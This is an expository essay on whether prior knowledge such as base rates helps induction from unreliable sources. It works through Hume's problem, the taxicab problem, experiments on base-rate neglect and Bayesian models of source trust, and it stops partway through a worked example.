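# Does Prior Knowledge Help Induction from Unreliable Reports, and Does Induction Always Need It?

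## The question and the terms it needs

Induction is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not, or to general laws that cover both. Someone who expects bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has is reasoning inductively. So is someone who believes a witness, a medical test or a newspaper because such sources have usually been right before. These sources are sometimes wrong, and the people who rely on them often do not know their error rate. Philosophers and psychologists who study induction ask how much prior knowledge helps, such as knowing how often claims of a given kind are true. They also ask whether anyone could learn from observation without any prior knowledge.

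Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) raise both questions within two sentences of each other in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. They simulated agents that had to judge a hypothesis and the quality of their source at the same time, and they report that agents with some prior knowledge got "somewhat better results". They then mention a much broader claim, that induction "perhaps paradoxically" always has to be based on knowledge. For this they cite von Sydow's *Towards a Flexible Bayesian and Deontic Logic* (2006), a doctoral thesis on how people test rules.

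The simulation result compares the accuracy of some agents with that of others under particular settings, and different settings could overturn it. The broader claim covers every induction, but evidence that knowledge helps does not show that learning without it is impossible. Only the broader claim raises the apparent paradox. People are supposed to gain their knowledge of the world by induction, so if induction always needs prior knowledge, it is unclear where the first piece of knowledge came from.

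### Terms

Deductive reasoning cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but its conclusion contains only what was already in the premises. Inductive conclusions go beyond their premises, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, so they can be false even when every premise is true.

Each case considered here involves a hypothesis, which is either true or false, and a source that reports it as one or the other. Suppose a dealer asks an appraiser whether a coin is forged. The *base rate* is how often the hypothesis is true in the relevant class of cases. If one coin in ten on this market is forged, the base rate is 0.1. The *prior* is the probability the dealer gives to forgery before hearing from the appraiser. It may equal the base rate, but a dealer who has never looked into how common forgeries are may start from 0.5 or any other probability.

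The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the report if that hypothesis is true. The term is misleading because in ordinary English it would mean the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this choice of term "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

*Reliability* is the probability that a source reports the truth. Von Sydow and colleagues give each source a single figure, which is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. Medical statisticians usually give a test two figures, its sensitivity (how often it detects a disease that is present) and its specificity (how often it clears a healthy patient). A single figure is enough only when these two are equal. *Trust* is the agent's own estimate of a source's reliability. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note that this usage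 is technical and that philosophers also use the word in other senses.

A source with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A source below 0.5 is *anti-reliable*, meaning it is wrong more often than right. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale mixed up, which reads "hot" when it is cold. An anti-reliable source still carries information, since someone who knew about the mix-up could reverse the readings. But it is likely to mislead anyone who doesn't know it is anti-reliable.

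The *squared error*, or Brier score, measures accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the agent's probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes get the highest scores. A dealer who gives forgery a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the coin is forged and 0.81 if it is genuine. A dealer who stays at 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

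### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule fixes how far a report should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a source of reliability *r* that reports "true", the ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*).

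If the appraiser is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With a base rate of one in ten, the odds of forgery start at 1 to 9. After the appraiser says "forged", they rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31, so the coin is still probably genuine. A second dealer who hears the same report but starts at even odds ends at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

Over many coins, the dealer who starts from the true base rate has an average squared error of about 0.075, and the dealer who starts from even odds averages 0.16. Someone who never consulted the appraiser and answered 0.1, the true base rate, for every coin would average 0.09. So in this market, combining a fairly good appraiser with a badly wrong prior gives worse estimates than using the base rate alone.

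The example depends on both dealers knowing that the appraiser's reliability is 0.8. Scientists often design experiments so that they can agree on the likelihoods, and any remaining dispute about what a result means comes down to their priors. But people who rely on an unfamiliar witness have to estimate the likelihoods as well.

### What an agent may know beforehand

"Prior knowledge" covers at least three things, and an agent can have one of them while lacking the others.

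It may know how often claims of the relevant kind are true. A doctor who knows how common a disease is can use that rate as the prior for a patient about whom nothing else is known. The agents had this kind of knowledge in the simulations that von Sydow and colleagues describe, which come from the earlier paper *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). The experimenters set each agent's prior equal to the true base rate.

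An agent may also know how good its source is. It can find out in two main ways. *Outcome-based updating* compares a source's past reports with outcomes that later became known, as when a manufacturer checks pregnancy tests against actual pregnancies. *Belief-based updating* (also called expectation-based updating) judges the source by how well its report fits what the agent already believes. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the listener should believe it slightly more but trust the stranger less. This method can be used almost anywhere because it doesn't require knowing the outcome, but an agent whose beliefs are wrong may lose trust in sources that are right. A *fixed-trust agent* revises its belief in the hypothesis but not its trust in the source. Even without a track record, an agent may know something about sources in general. Merdes and colleagues think it reasonable to assume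 that what people say is more often true than false, since talking would otherwise hardly be worthwhile, though this gives little guidance about any particular speaker.

Knowledge of how the reports were produced is easier to overlook. Suppose two appraisers both call the coin a forgery, and each is right 80% of the time. If they worked independently, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and with a base rate of one in ten the probability of forgery rises to 0.64. If the second appraiser copied the first, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.31, even though the base rate and the appraisers' records are the same as before.

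Merdes and colleagues give another illustration, using two formal models of testimony. Suppose a source is asked the same question three times and answers yes, no, yes. In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. A perfect source cannot contradict itself, so this one must be answering at random, and an agent that considers all three answers together returns to its prior. Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. The same three answers are compatible with many of these degrees, and which ones the agent comes to favour depends on its initial beliefs. For an agent sure that the source is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, one yes cancels the no, and the other multiplies the agent's odds on yes by four. The answers alone don't determine which of these treatments is correct.

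### Hume's dilemma

The broader claim about induction goes back to an argument by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who published it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who infers something unobserved from what they have observed supposes that the unobserved resembles the observed.
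2. An argument for that supposition would have to be either demonstrative, which for Hume means that denying its conclusion is a contradiction, or probable, which means that it draws on experience.
3. No demonstrative argument will do, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable and involves no contradiction.
4. No probable argument will do, because every argument from experience already relies on the supposition.
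5. There is therefore no argument for the supposition, and no chain of reasoning leads from the observed to the unobserved.

Hume supports the third step with things that anyone can imagine, such as a substance that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt, or trees that flourish in December. He writes of the fourth step that an argument from experience would be "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". Replying that induction has worked in the past makes the same assumption, since past success is a reason to rely on induction tomorrow only if the future resembles the past.

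Readers dispute how much the argument establishes, and Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, notes that they do not even agree on what Hume was trying to prove. Most add the further step that inductive conclusions have no justification without a chain of reasoning. Others, among them Don Garrett and David Owen, take Hume to be describing how the mind works, so on their reading the argument ends at the fifth step. Hume did not advise people to give up induction. He thought that custom leads them to it and that no philosophical argument would break the habit.

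The dilemma matters in practice for the study of unreliable sources. An agent that checks an appraiser's record learns how good the appraiser was, but to use the record on the next coin, it has to assume that the appraiser has not changed. Von Sydow and colleagues make this assumption, for simplicity, when they explain outcome-based updating. They also see a regress in the method, because it treats the final outcomes as certain. Nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby, and interpreting even those requires background knowledge. They suggest that background knowledge might justify such high confidence in observations, perhaps through "virtuous circles" in which inductions support one another. Hume's fourth step casts doubt on whether such circles can be virtuous.

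### What "needs background knowledge" can mean

Background knowledge is whatever an agent brings to the evidence, whether facts, base rates or assumptions about how the evidence arises. The claim that induction always needs background knowledge can mean three different things.

On the *relevance reading*, whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on what else the agent believes. Bayesian philosophers accept this almost by definition, because for them evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a person's other degrees of belief. If the dealer thinks the appraiser is right 80% of the time, the word "forged" raises the probability of forgery from 0.1 to 0.31. If the dealer thinks the appraiser is right only 20% of the time, the same word lowers it to about 0.03. Merdes and colleagues are uneasy about this feature of Olsson's model, in which an agent's starting beliefs can decide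 whether a report counts for or against a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives an example that doesn't involve testimony, of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Because we know how ageing works, a long run of such birthdays gives us no reason to expect another. The relevance reading does not require the other beliefs to be true, so it also applies to a dealer who wrongly distrusts a good appraiser.

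The *assumption reading* is that induction cannot begin without some assumption about the world, true or not. Suppose 90 of 100 balls drawn from an urn, each put back before the next draw, were white. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that the next ball is white by adding 1 to the number of white balls, adding 2 to the number of draws, and dividing the first sum by the second. That gives 91/102, or about 0.89. His rule follows from probability theory only if the draws are independent, the mix of balls stays the same, and every possible mix was equally probable at the start. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a family of such rules. A more cautious one adds 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, which gives 0.83, and the draws alone give no reason to prefer either figure.

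Colin Howson concluded that induction can be justified much as logic is, as reasoning that is sound given suitable premises, at least one of which must be about the world. People can use probability theory to work out what follows from their assumptions and observations together, but they can follow it perfectly and still have false assumptions. In the simulations, even an agent that starts from even odds is making an assumption, because it has a prior of 0.5. Comparing it with an agent that has the true base rate shows how much a correct assumption helps, but not whether an agent could manage without any assumption.

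On the *knowledge reading*, which is the most demanding, the agent must know, or at least have justification for, whatever its inductions rest on. Leibniz held a similar view decades before Hume. In a text of 1670, he argued that experience of fires cannot make it certain that all fires burn without further principles, above all that like causes have like effects. He added that these principles could not come from induction, because they would then need further principles, without end. He thought that reason supplied them. By Hume's third step, reason cannot do so, because it cannot rule out a change in the course of nature.

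Some recent philosophers hold that Hume was wrong to look for one supposition behind all inductions. If each induction rests on its own particular facts, and other inductions support those facts, the reasoning is not circular. The justifications still form a chain, and these philosophers disagree about whether it ends acceptably. Externalists about justification instead deny that the agent needs such a justification. They hold that a person can reach a justified conclusion with a rule that is in fact reliable, without knowing or even having reason to believe that it is. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to some basic principles, including the uniformity of nature, without having argued for them. Wesley Salmon had already objected that unsupported postulates of this sort turn scientific method into "a matter of faith".

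Hume's own account also counts against the knowledge reading. He imagines an intelligent adult who arrives suddenly in the world. At first this person can infer nothing beyond what is in front of them. After seeing the same two things occur together many times, they begin to expect one when they see the other, although they don't know why the two are connected and have no argument that the pattern will last. On Hume's view, they needed experience and a habit of mind. If a habit can take the place of knowledge, induction may always need something from whoever performs it, but that need not be knowledge.

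## A witness whose error rate is known: the taxicab problem

The value of a base rate is easiest to measure when the agent already knows how reliable its source is. A standard example in psychology is the taxicab problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the early 1970s. A taxicab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 15% of cabs are blue and 85% are green. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that they identify each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

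The answer is 41%, though most people say 80%. If each colour's share of accidents equals its share of the cabs, blue cabs cause 150 of every 1,000 such accidents and green cabs cause 850. The witness correctly calls 120 of the blue cabs blue and mistakenly calls 170 of the green cabs blue, so 120 of the 290 "blue" reports are right, or 41%. Working in odds gives the same answer, since 15/85 × 4 = 12/17 and 12/(12 + 17) ≈ 0.41.

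*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) describes a "very seductive" argument for 80%: the witness gets 80% of colours right, so this identification has an 80% chance of being right. The argument doesn't account for the witness having named the rarer colour. When this witness says "green", they are right 680 times out of 710, or 96% of the time. The 80% figure is an average over reports of both colours, so it is too low for "green" reports and too high for reports of the rarer colour.

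### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Squared error puts a number on the cost of leaving something out. An agent that ignores the base rate says 0.8 after "blue" and 0.2 after "green", so its error is 0.2² when the witness is right and 0.8² when the witness is wrong:

0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.16

An agent that ignores the witness says 0.15 every time:

0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.128

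An agent that uses both says 0.414 after "blue" and 0.042 after "green". Its average runs over the four combinations of cab and report, starting with the blue cabs:

0.12 × 0.586² + 0.03 × 0.958² + 0.17 × 0.414² + 0.68 × 0.042² = 0.099

Finally, suppose an agent has the colours the wrong way round and believes that 85% of the cabs are blue. It says 0.958 after "blue" and 0.586 after "green":

0.12 × 0.042² + 0.03 × 0.414² + 0.17 × 0.958² + 0.68 × 0.586² = 0.395

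| Agent | Probability of blue after "blue" | Probability of blue after "green" | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate and the witness | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.099 |
| Ignores the witness | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.128 |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Believes that 85% of cabs are blue | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.395 |

So the true base rate cuts the error of an agent that had only the witness by more than a third, while a badly wrong one more than doubles it. Small mistakes in the base rate add little error. An agent that thinks 20% of the cabs are blue has an average error of 0.101, barely worse than one with the exact figure. In this example, any prior below one half gives a lower average error than ignoring the base rate. Even an agent that is certain no cab is blue has an average error of 0.15, because it is wrong only about the 150 blue ones.

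The witness makes no difference to an agent that only has to name the more probable colour. The probability of blue stays below one half whatever the witness says, so the agent always names green and makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 accidents. Someone who repeated the witness's answer would make 200. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush discusses a factory example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler that works the same way. One widget in a thousand is defective, and the factory's detector gives a wrong result three times in a thousand. Smith, a worker who approves every widget untested, makes about 1,000 mistakes per million, while his colleague Jones, who relies on the detector, makes about 3,000.

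Smith's mistakes are all defective widgets that go on sale. Jones lets only 3 of those through, but she rejects 2,997 good ones. Roush points out that the number of mistakes doesn't settle which method is better, since a maker of masks for health workers would care far more about one kind than the other. An inspector who knows the base rate and also uses the detector can be 0.999997 confident that an approved widget is sound, up from 0.999 before the test. The inspector also knows that a rejected widget has only a one in four chance of being defective, and could test the rejects again before throwing them away.

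### Price's lottery

A low base rate does not always weaken a report this much. Hume argued in the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry* that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes more unusual. Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, replied in his *Four Dissertations* that people readily believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, even though the odds against that result were enormous.

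Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. A witness who names the winning ticket correctly 80% of the time says that ticket 4,271 won. When the witness is wrong, they are equally likely to name any of the losing tickets. The prior odds on ticket 4,271 are 1 to 9,999. If it won, the probability of this report is 0.8. If another ticket won, the witness has to make a mistake and then happen to pick 4,271 out of 9,999 losing tickets, which has a probability of 0.2/9,999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 × 9,999, and the posterior odds are:

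1/9,999 × (4 × 9,999) = 4

That is a probability of 0.8, the same as the witness's reliability, and it would still be 0.8 with a million tickets. Over 100,000 draws, ticket 4,271 wins about ten times, and the witness correctly reports eight of those wins. The witness also names the wrong ticket in about 20,000 of the other draws, but names ticket 4,271 in only about two of them.

The taxicab witness can be wrong about a cab in only one way, by naming the other color. Every mistake about a green cab is therefore a report of "blue", and green cabs are so common that these false reports outnumber the true reports of "blue". McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that an outcome that is improbable only because it is so specific does not lower a witness's credibility. She adds that a report can strongly support its content even when the witness does lose credibility.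 The taxicab case is an example, since the witness's report raises the probability that the cab was blue from 0.15 to 0.41.

The lottery result depends on how the witness's errors are spread across the tickets. Suppose a friend of the witness holds ticket 4,271, and the witness names that ticket in half of all mistaken reports. In 100,000 draws, the witness would name it wrongly about 10,000 times and correctly about eight times, so a report that it won would leave the probability that it did below one in a thousand. The probability would be even lower after a "yes" from a witness who answers the question "Did ticket 4,271 win?" with 80% reliability. Price's reply to Hume has the same limit. If mistaken or dishonest witnesses favor miracles, as this witness favors one ticket, reports of miracles are not like lottery reports with evenly spread errors.

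### Can listening make an agent less accurate?

The agent that believes 85% of the cabs are blue does very badly, but it would do even worse without the witness. If it always said 0.85, its average squared error would be 0.62, and listening to the witness reduces this to 0.395. Goldman and Shaked (1991), in *Results on inquiry and truth possession*, proved that if an agent has the right likelihoods, every experiment increases its "truth possession" on average, whatever its prior, although an agent already certain of something will not change its probability. In the simplest case, truth possession is the probability that the agent gives to the true hypothesis.

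The proof for a true hypothesis is short. Call the agent's prior *p*. Let *a* be the probability of a given report if the hypothesis is true, and *m* the probability of that report by the agent's own reckoning, before it knows whether the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the report changes the agent's probability to *p* × *a*/*m*. Since the hypothesis is in fact true, the report arrives with probability *a*, so the average probability after listening is:

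*p* × (sum of *a*²/*m* over all possible reports)

The values of *a* and the values of *m* each add up to 1, so the sum in brackets equals 1 plus the sum of (*a* − *m*)²/*m*. Squares cannot be negative, so the average is never below *p*, and it is above *p* whenever the reports carry information. The same argument works for the negation when the hypothesis is false.

This guarantee does not extend to squared error. Take an agent that gives a true hypothesis a prior of 0.95 and consults a source with a reliability of 0.8. A correct report raises its probability to 0.987, and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.826. The average is 0.8 × 0.987 + 0.2 × 0.826 = 0.955, slightly higher than before, as the theorem requires. But the squared error was 0.05² = 0.0025 before the report, and afterwards it averages:

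0.8 × 0.013² + 0.2 × 0.174² = 0.006

The agent was already nearly right, so a correct report could improve its estimate only slightly. One report in five is incorrect and makes the estimate much worse, and squaring the error magnifies this effect.

Squared error is nevertheless the better measure. Fallis and Liddell, in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, argue that every scientifically acceptable measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that agents expect to score best by stating the probability they really hold. The probability given to the truth is not a proper score, because an agent that thinks blue has a probability of 0.41 could expect a higher score by claiming to be certain of green. Goldman and Shaked's guarantee covers reciprocally convex measures, and Fallis and Liddell show that no proper scoring rule with a limit on its penalties is reciprocally convex. The guarantee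 therefore doesn't cover squared error, which can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score has no limit, and the agent in the example does gain on it on average.

For squared error, the agent is guaranteed only to expect an improvement from listening to the source. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a similar theorem from Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, which says that people who update by Bayes' rule never expect an informed decision to be worse than an uninformed one. Whether the agent's expectation is correct depends on the base rate. If 95% of the hypotheses to which the agent gives 0.95 are true, listening lowers its average squared error from 0.0475 to 0.043. If more than about 98% are true, the agent's initial 0.95 is too cautious, and listening raises its average error. An agent that knows the base rate can avoid this, because its expectation then matches what happens.

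### How people answer

Bar-Hillel gave problems like this one to about 1,500 people. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who answered them as part of their entrance exams, so they presumably tried hard. On her version of the taxicab problem, which swaps the two colours, 36% answered exactly 80%. This was also the median answer, and only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. In earlier experiments with variations on the problem, people still relied on the witness alone when they heard about the witness first, when the base rate was 60%, and when the problem used words such as "most" instead of figures. In an experiment by Max Hammerton that left out the base rate, people did not seem to notice that anything was missing.

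This tendency, called base-rate neglect, does not come from a general inability to use two pieces of information. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, a witness who was right 80% of the time named the rarer colour, and one who was right 70% of the time named the common one. Of 27 people, 14 answered 55%, which is halfway between what each witness would suggest alone. When both witnesses named the rarer colour, 24 of 29 people said 75%. They were averaging, but reports from independent witnesses multiply the odds, which raises a prior of one half to 0.90 and the true base rate to 0.62. The 24 people therefore gave too little weight to the witnesses' agreement and ignored the base rate, and these two mistakes partly cancelled out.

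Her explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems, and combine two pieces only if they seem about equally relevant. They rank information about the particular case above general information, and causes above what they see as mere statistics. To test this, she kept the numbers the same but wrote problems in which the base rate seemed more relevant or the specific evidence less relevant. In one, a pumping station has two motors, and one of them has caused 85% of its breakdowns. A device that identifies the faulty motor correctly 80% of the time indicates the other one. The median answer among 39 people was 40%. In another, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom. Intercoms are in 80% of cabs of the rarer colour and 20% of the others, and the median answer was 48%.

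These medians are close to 41%, but the motor problem was one of five with the same structure and different stories. The medians for the five ranged from 38% to 75%, and in three of them the most common answer was still 80%. Changing how relevant the base rate looks clearly changes people's answers, but the account does not predict by how much. It also doesn't show that people who answer 40% have done anything like Bayes' calculation, since many rough compromises between 15% and 80% are close to 40%.

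*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* proposes instead that people report how strong the evidence is when they should report how probable the hypothesis is. The witness's report is fairly strong evidence that the cab was blue, whatever the proportion of blue cabs. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, goes further and argues that most supposed errors of this kind do not violate probability theory, partly because psychologists have confused the probability of a single event with a relative frequency. Later experiments found that stating problems as frequencies usually reduces base-rate neglect without removing it.

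People also neglect priors that they have supplied themselves. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) showed participants a picture of a bag of red and blue chips. In the main part of the first experiment, 107 people charted how probable they thought each proportion of red chips was, saw four red chips and one blue, and then drew the chart again. Most disregarded their first chart completely or almost completely. The neglect was weaker in two further experiments, in which the researchers told participants the prior. Many people were also conservative, meaning that they revised their beliefs less in response to the chips than Bayes' rule requires. People's neglect of their own priors is hard to reconcile with the idea that they ignore base rates only because they distrust the experimenter's figures.

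In *Exploring Information Use in Children's Decision-Making*, Gualtieri, Buchsbaum and Denison (2019) turned the problem into a story for four- and five-year-olds. Ten dogs are in a park, eight wearing, say, blue collars and two wearing yellow. One dog runs off with a blanket over its collar, and a girl who saw it says that the collar is yellow. The children know that she named the colours of six collars the day before and got either five or three right. Each condition had 40 children. When the girl had got five right, 85% agreed with her that the collar was yellow, compared with only 35% when she had got three right. Among children who heard no witness, 78% chose the more common colour.

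Gualtieri and colleagues conclude that children neglect base rates when a witness has been accurate. They calculate that about 45% of the children would have chosen blue if they had combined the two sources correctly, but only 15% did. However, the children had to name a colour rather than give a probability. If the girl's reliability is 5/6, the odds on yellow are 2/8 × 5, which gives a probability of 0.56. A child who combined the sources perfectly and wanted to be right would therefore always say yellow. The experiment cannot show whether the 85% who chose yellow neglected the base rate or judged well. Six collars are also too few to establish the girl's exact reliability, and *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* builds this complication into a modified taxicab problem.

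The adult results are harder to explain away because adults gave probabilities. It is less clear how far these results generalise. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, note that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extreme values.

### Which cabs count?

The calculation of 41% assumes that the proportion of blue cabs among all the city's cabs, 15%, is the right base rate for this accident. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that psychologists were entitled to assume this. The question concerns a cab that hit someone at night and drove off, and blue cabs might do most of the night work or have more careless drivers. On this view, an agent is obliged to use a base rate only if its *reference class*, the group of cases from which the rate was calculated, fits the case being judged. The psychologist Jonathan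 Koehler similarly warned that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous or unreliable.

Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, thought that Koehler had still not distinguished sharply enough between being permitted and being required to use a base rate as one's probability. Levi also suggested that an agent's probability may be indeterminate. If all an agent knows is that blue cabs cause between 15% and 50% of such accidents, then given the witness's report, the probability that the cab was blue ranges from 0.41 to 0.80, and the agent need not choose a single figure within that range.

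Welsh and Navarro (2007) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that people reasonably give a base rate less weight when it is old, comes from elsewhere, rests on few observations or was collected by someone else. For example, if someone has seen 999 swans in Europe, all of them white, and the first swan they see in Australia is black, it would be foolish to keep expecting 99.9% of swans to be white. In their experiment, 20 people imagined surveying an alien planet and combined an earlier sample with a new one. The 14 included in the analysis gave more weight to an earlier sample that was recent, local and their own than to one that was old, distant and second-hand. But in 23 of the 24 conditions, including nearly all those with the trustworthy sample, their average estimate was still closer to the new data than the estimate from Bayes' rule.

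So distrust of the base rate can explain part of the neglect but not all of it. Defending the answer of 80% in this way is also difficult because Bar-Hillel reports that people do use the base rate when they have no other information. If the proportion of blue cabs in the city had no bearing on the accident, it would have had none before the witness spoke either.

The objection also doesn't make 80% the right answer. That answer is correct only if blue cabs cause half of all such accidents, so each blue cab would have to be about 5.7 times as likely to cause one as each green cab. Nothing in the problem suggests this. The citywide figure of 15% is useful even if it is only roughly right. An agent that uses it has a lower average squared error than one that ignores the base rate, as long as blue cabs cause less than about 29% of the accidents. That limit allows each blue cab to be more than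 twice as dangerous as a green one.

An agent who has the figures for a better reference class should use it instead of a worse one. Bar-Hillel says that if the police know what share of the cabs in that part of town are blue, they can use that share instead of the citywide one. In her view, they cannot discard the citywide figure if the local one is only an estimate.

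## A simulated agent that must judge its source with no base rate

In the taxicab problem, the court has tested the witness's accuracy and knows what share of the city's cabs are blue. People often have neither figure. Someone who reads a stranger's claim online usually can't look up the stranger's record and may not know how often claims of that kind are true, so they have to judge the claim and the stranger at the same time. Philosophers have built formal models of an agent in this position, and researchers have run simulations to measure how accurate its beliefs become.

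### Two ways to learn about a source

Outcome-based updating estimates the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule by counting. For a pregnancy test, the estimates are the share of pregnant women who tested positive and the share of other women who did. An agent with few results can combine them with a starting opinion, much as Laplace's rule does. Suppose its trust in a source is (correct reports + 2) / (checked reports + 3). Its trust starts at 2/3 and falls to 2/13, or about 0.15, if the first ten reports it checks are all wrong.

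Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that this method requires repeated events with observable outcomes. Whether Lee Harvey Oswald murdered John F. Kennedy concerns a single event, and a jury will probably hear a witness speak about only one case. Past outcomes can still help indirectly. If researchers have found that liars tend to speak or move their eyes in certain ways, a jury can look for those signs in a witness it knows nothing about. But most people never meet the climate scientists whose findings they read about, so they can't look for such signs.

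An agent with no base rate for its source can keep to an assumed level of reliability, as a fixed-trust agent does. To learn anything about the source, it has to use belief-based updating.

### Do people judge sources by what they say?

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate someone's reliability from 0 to 10, then to rate the same person again after imagining them make a claim. For example, some participants were told that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Michael said either that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, or that valium is. Across six topics, expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by about 1.1.

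The participants did not know that the unexpected claims were false. Other groups rated how convincing the claims were before hearing of any source, and gave the unexpected ones average scores of about 3 and 4.3 out of 10. They found these claims doubtful but possible, so the drop in trust came from what people believed rather than from a known mistake.

A repeat of the experiment with 79 people recruited online gave a similar result for expected claims. For unexpected claims, the estimated drop was only 0.2 points, too uncertain to show an effect. A further experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants read either an expected or an unexpected claim from a source, then all rated the same new claim from that source. Those who had read the expected claim found the new one more convincing by about 0.64 points, so they had apparently revised their trust without being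 asked.

The researchers also looked for signs that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, taking their word as evidence against a claim. When participants learned that a claim came from an unreliable source, they found it less convincing than when they had read it with no source, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Collins and colleagues conclude that people did treat these sources as anti-reliable. However, people who read a claim with no source may assume that it came from someone fairly competent. Learning that it came from a drug addict would remove that reason to believe it, so their rating could fall even if they think the drug addict's word is uninformative rather than misleading. The experiments also show only the direction in which people revise their trust, not whether they revise it by the amount that a formal model prescribes.

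### A source that is either perfect or random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source that isn't perfect is a randomizer, which says "true" with a fixed probability *a* whatever the facts are. The agent's trust, *t*, is the probability it gives to the source being perfect. If its belief in the hypothesis is *b*, it expects to hear "true" with probability:

*D* = *b* × (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *a*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*) × *a*

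The part before the central plus sign covers the case in which the hypothesis is true, when a perfect source says "true" and a randomizer may do so by luck. The rest covers the case in which the hypothesis is false, when only a randomizer could say "true". After hearing "true", the agent updates as follows:

new belief = *b* × (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *a*) / *D*

new trust = *b* × *t* / *D*

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and a trust of 2/3, and a randomizer says "true" half the time. One "true" report raises the agent's belief to 0.83 and leaves its trust unchanged. A second raises its belief to 0.96 and its trust to 0.77.

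Real sources seldom answer at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a minimal picture that an agent can form of a source it knows nothing about. An agent unsure whether its source is perfect or random also treats the next report as though it came from a source of intermediate reliability. In this example, a trust of 2/3 means expecting the source to be right five times out of six.

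*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for several independent sources of this kind. With the same figures, each witness who says "true" multiplies the odds by five, so two witnesses raise them from 1:1 to 25:1, a probability of 0.96. The agent in the example reached 0.96 after hearing one source twice, so it gave a source that repeats itself as much weight as two independent witnesses.

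It did so because it updates after each report and keeps only its new belief and trust. Merdes and colleagues built this step-by-step version for their simulations, to compare it with Olsson's model. Contradictions reduce trust less in this version than in the original. If the source says "true" and then "false", the agent's trust falls from 0.67 to 0.40 instead of to zero.

### A source of any reliability

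In the model Olsson developed with Staffan Angere, the agent's trust in a source is a probability distribution over every possible reliability *x*, from 0 to 1. In the simulations, the agent starts with a Beta(2,1) distribution, which weights each reliability in proportion to its size, so 0.8 gets twice the weight of 0.4. The mean of this distribution, *M*, is 2/3, so the agent thinks the source is more likely right than wrong but is far from sure.

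When the source says "true", the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, with its mean trust in place of the source's reliability:

new belief = *M* × *b* / (*M* × *b* + (1 − *M*) × (1 − *b*))

It also revises the weight on every possible reliability:

new weight on *x* = old weight on *x* × (*x* × *b* + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *b*)) / (*M* × *b* + (1 − *M*) × (1 − *b*))

The expression above the division line, *x* × *b* + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *b*), is the agent's probability that a source of reliability *x* would say "true". The source says this if the hypothesis is true and the source is right, or if the hypothesis is false and the source is wrong. The expression below the line is the average of this probability over all reliabilities. A reliability gains weight if it made the report more probable than average.

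Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.5 hears "true" twice. The first report raises its belief to 2/3. When the agent updates its trust, the upper expression is *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, which is 1/2 for every *x*. A perfect source, a coin-tosser and a habitual liar were all equally likely to say "true", so the weights stay the same. The agent had no opinion about the hypothesis, so it couldn't tell whether the source was right or wrong.

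By the second report, the agent does have an opinion. Its belief becomes:

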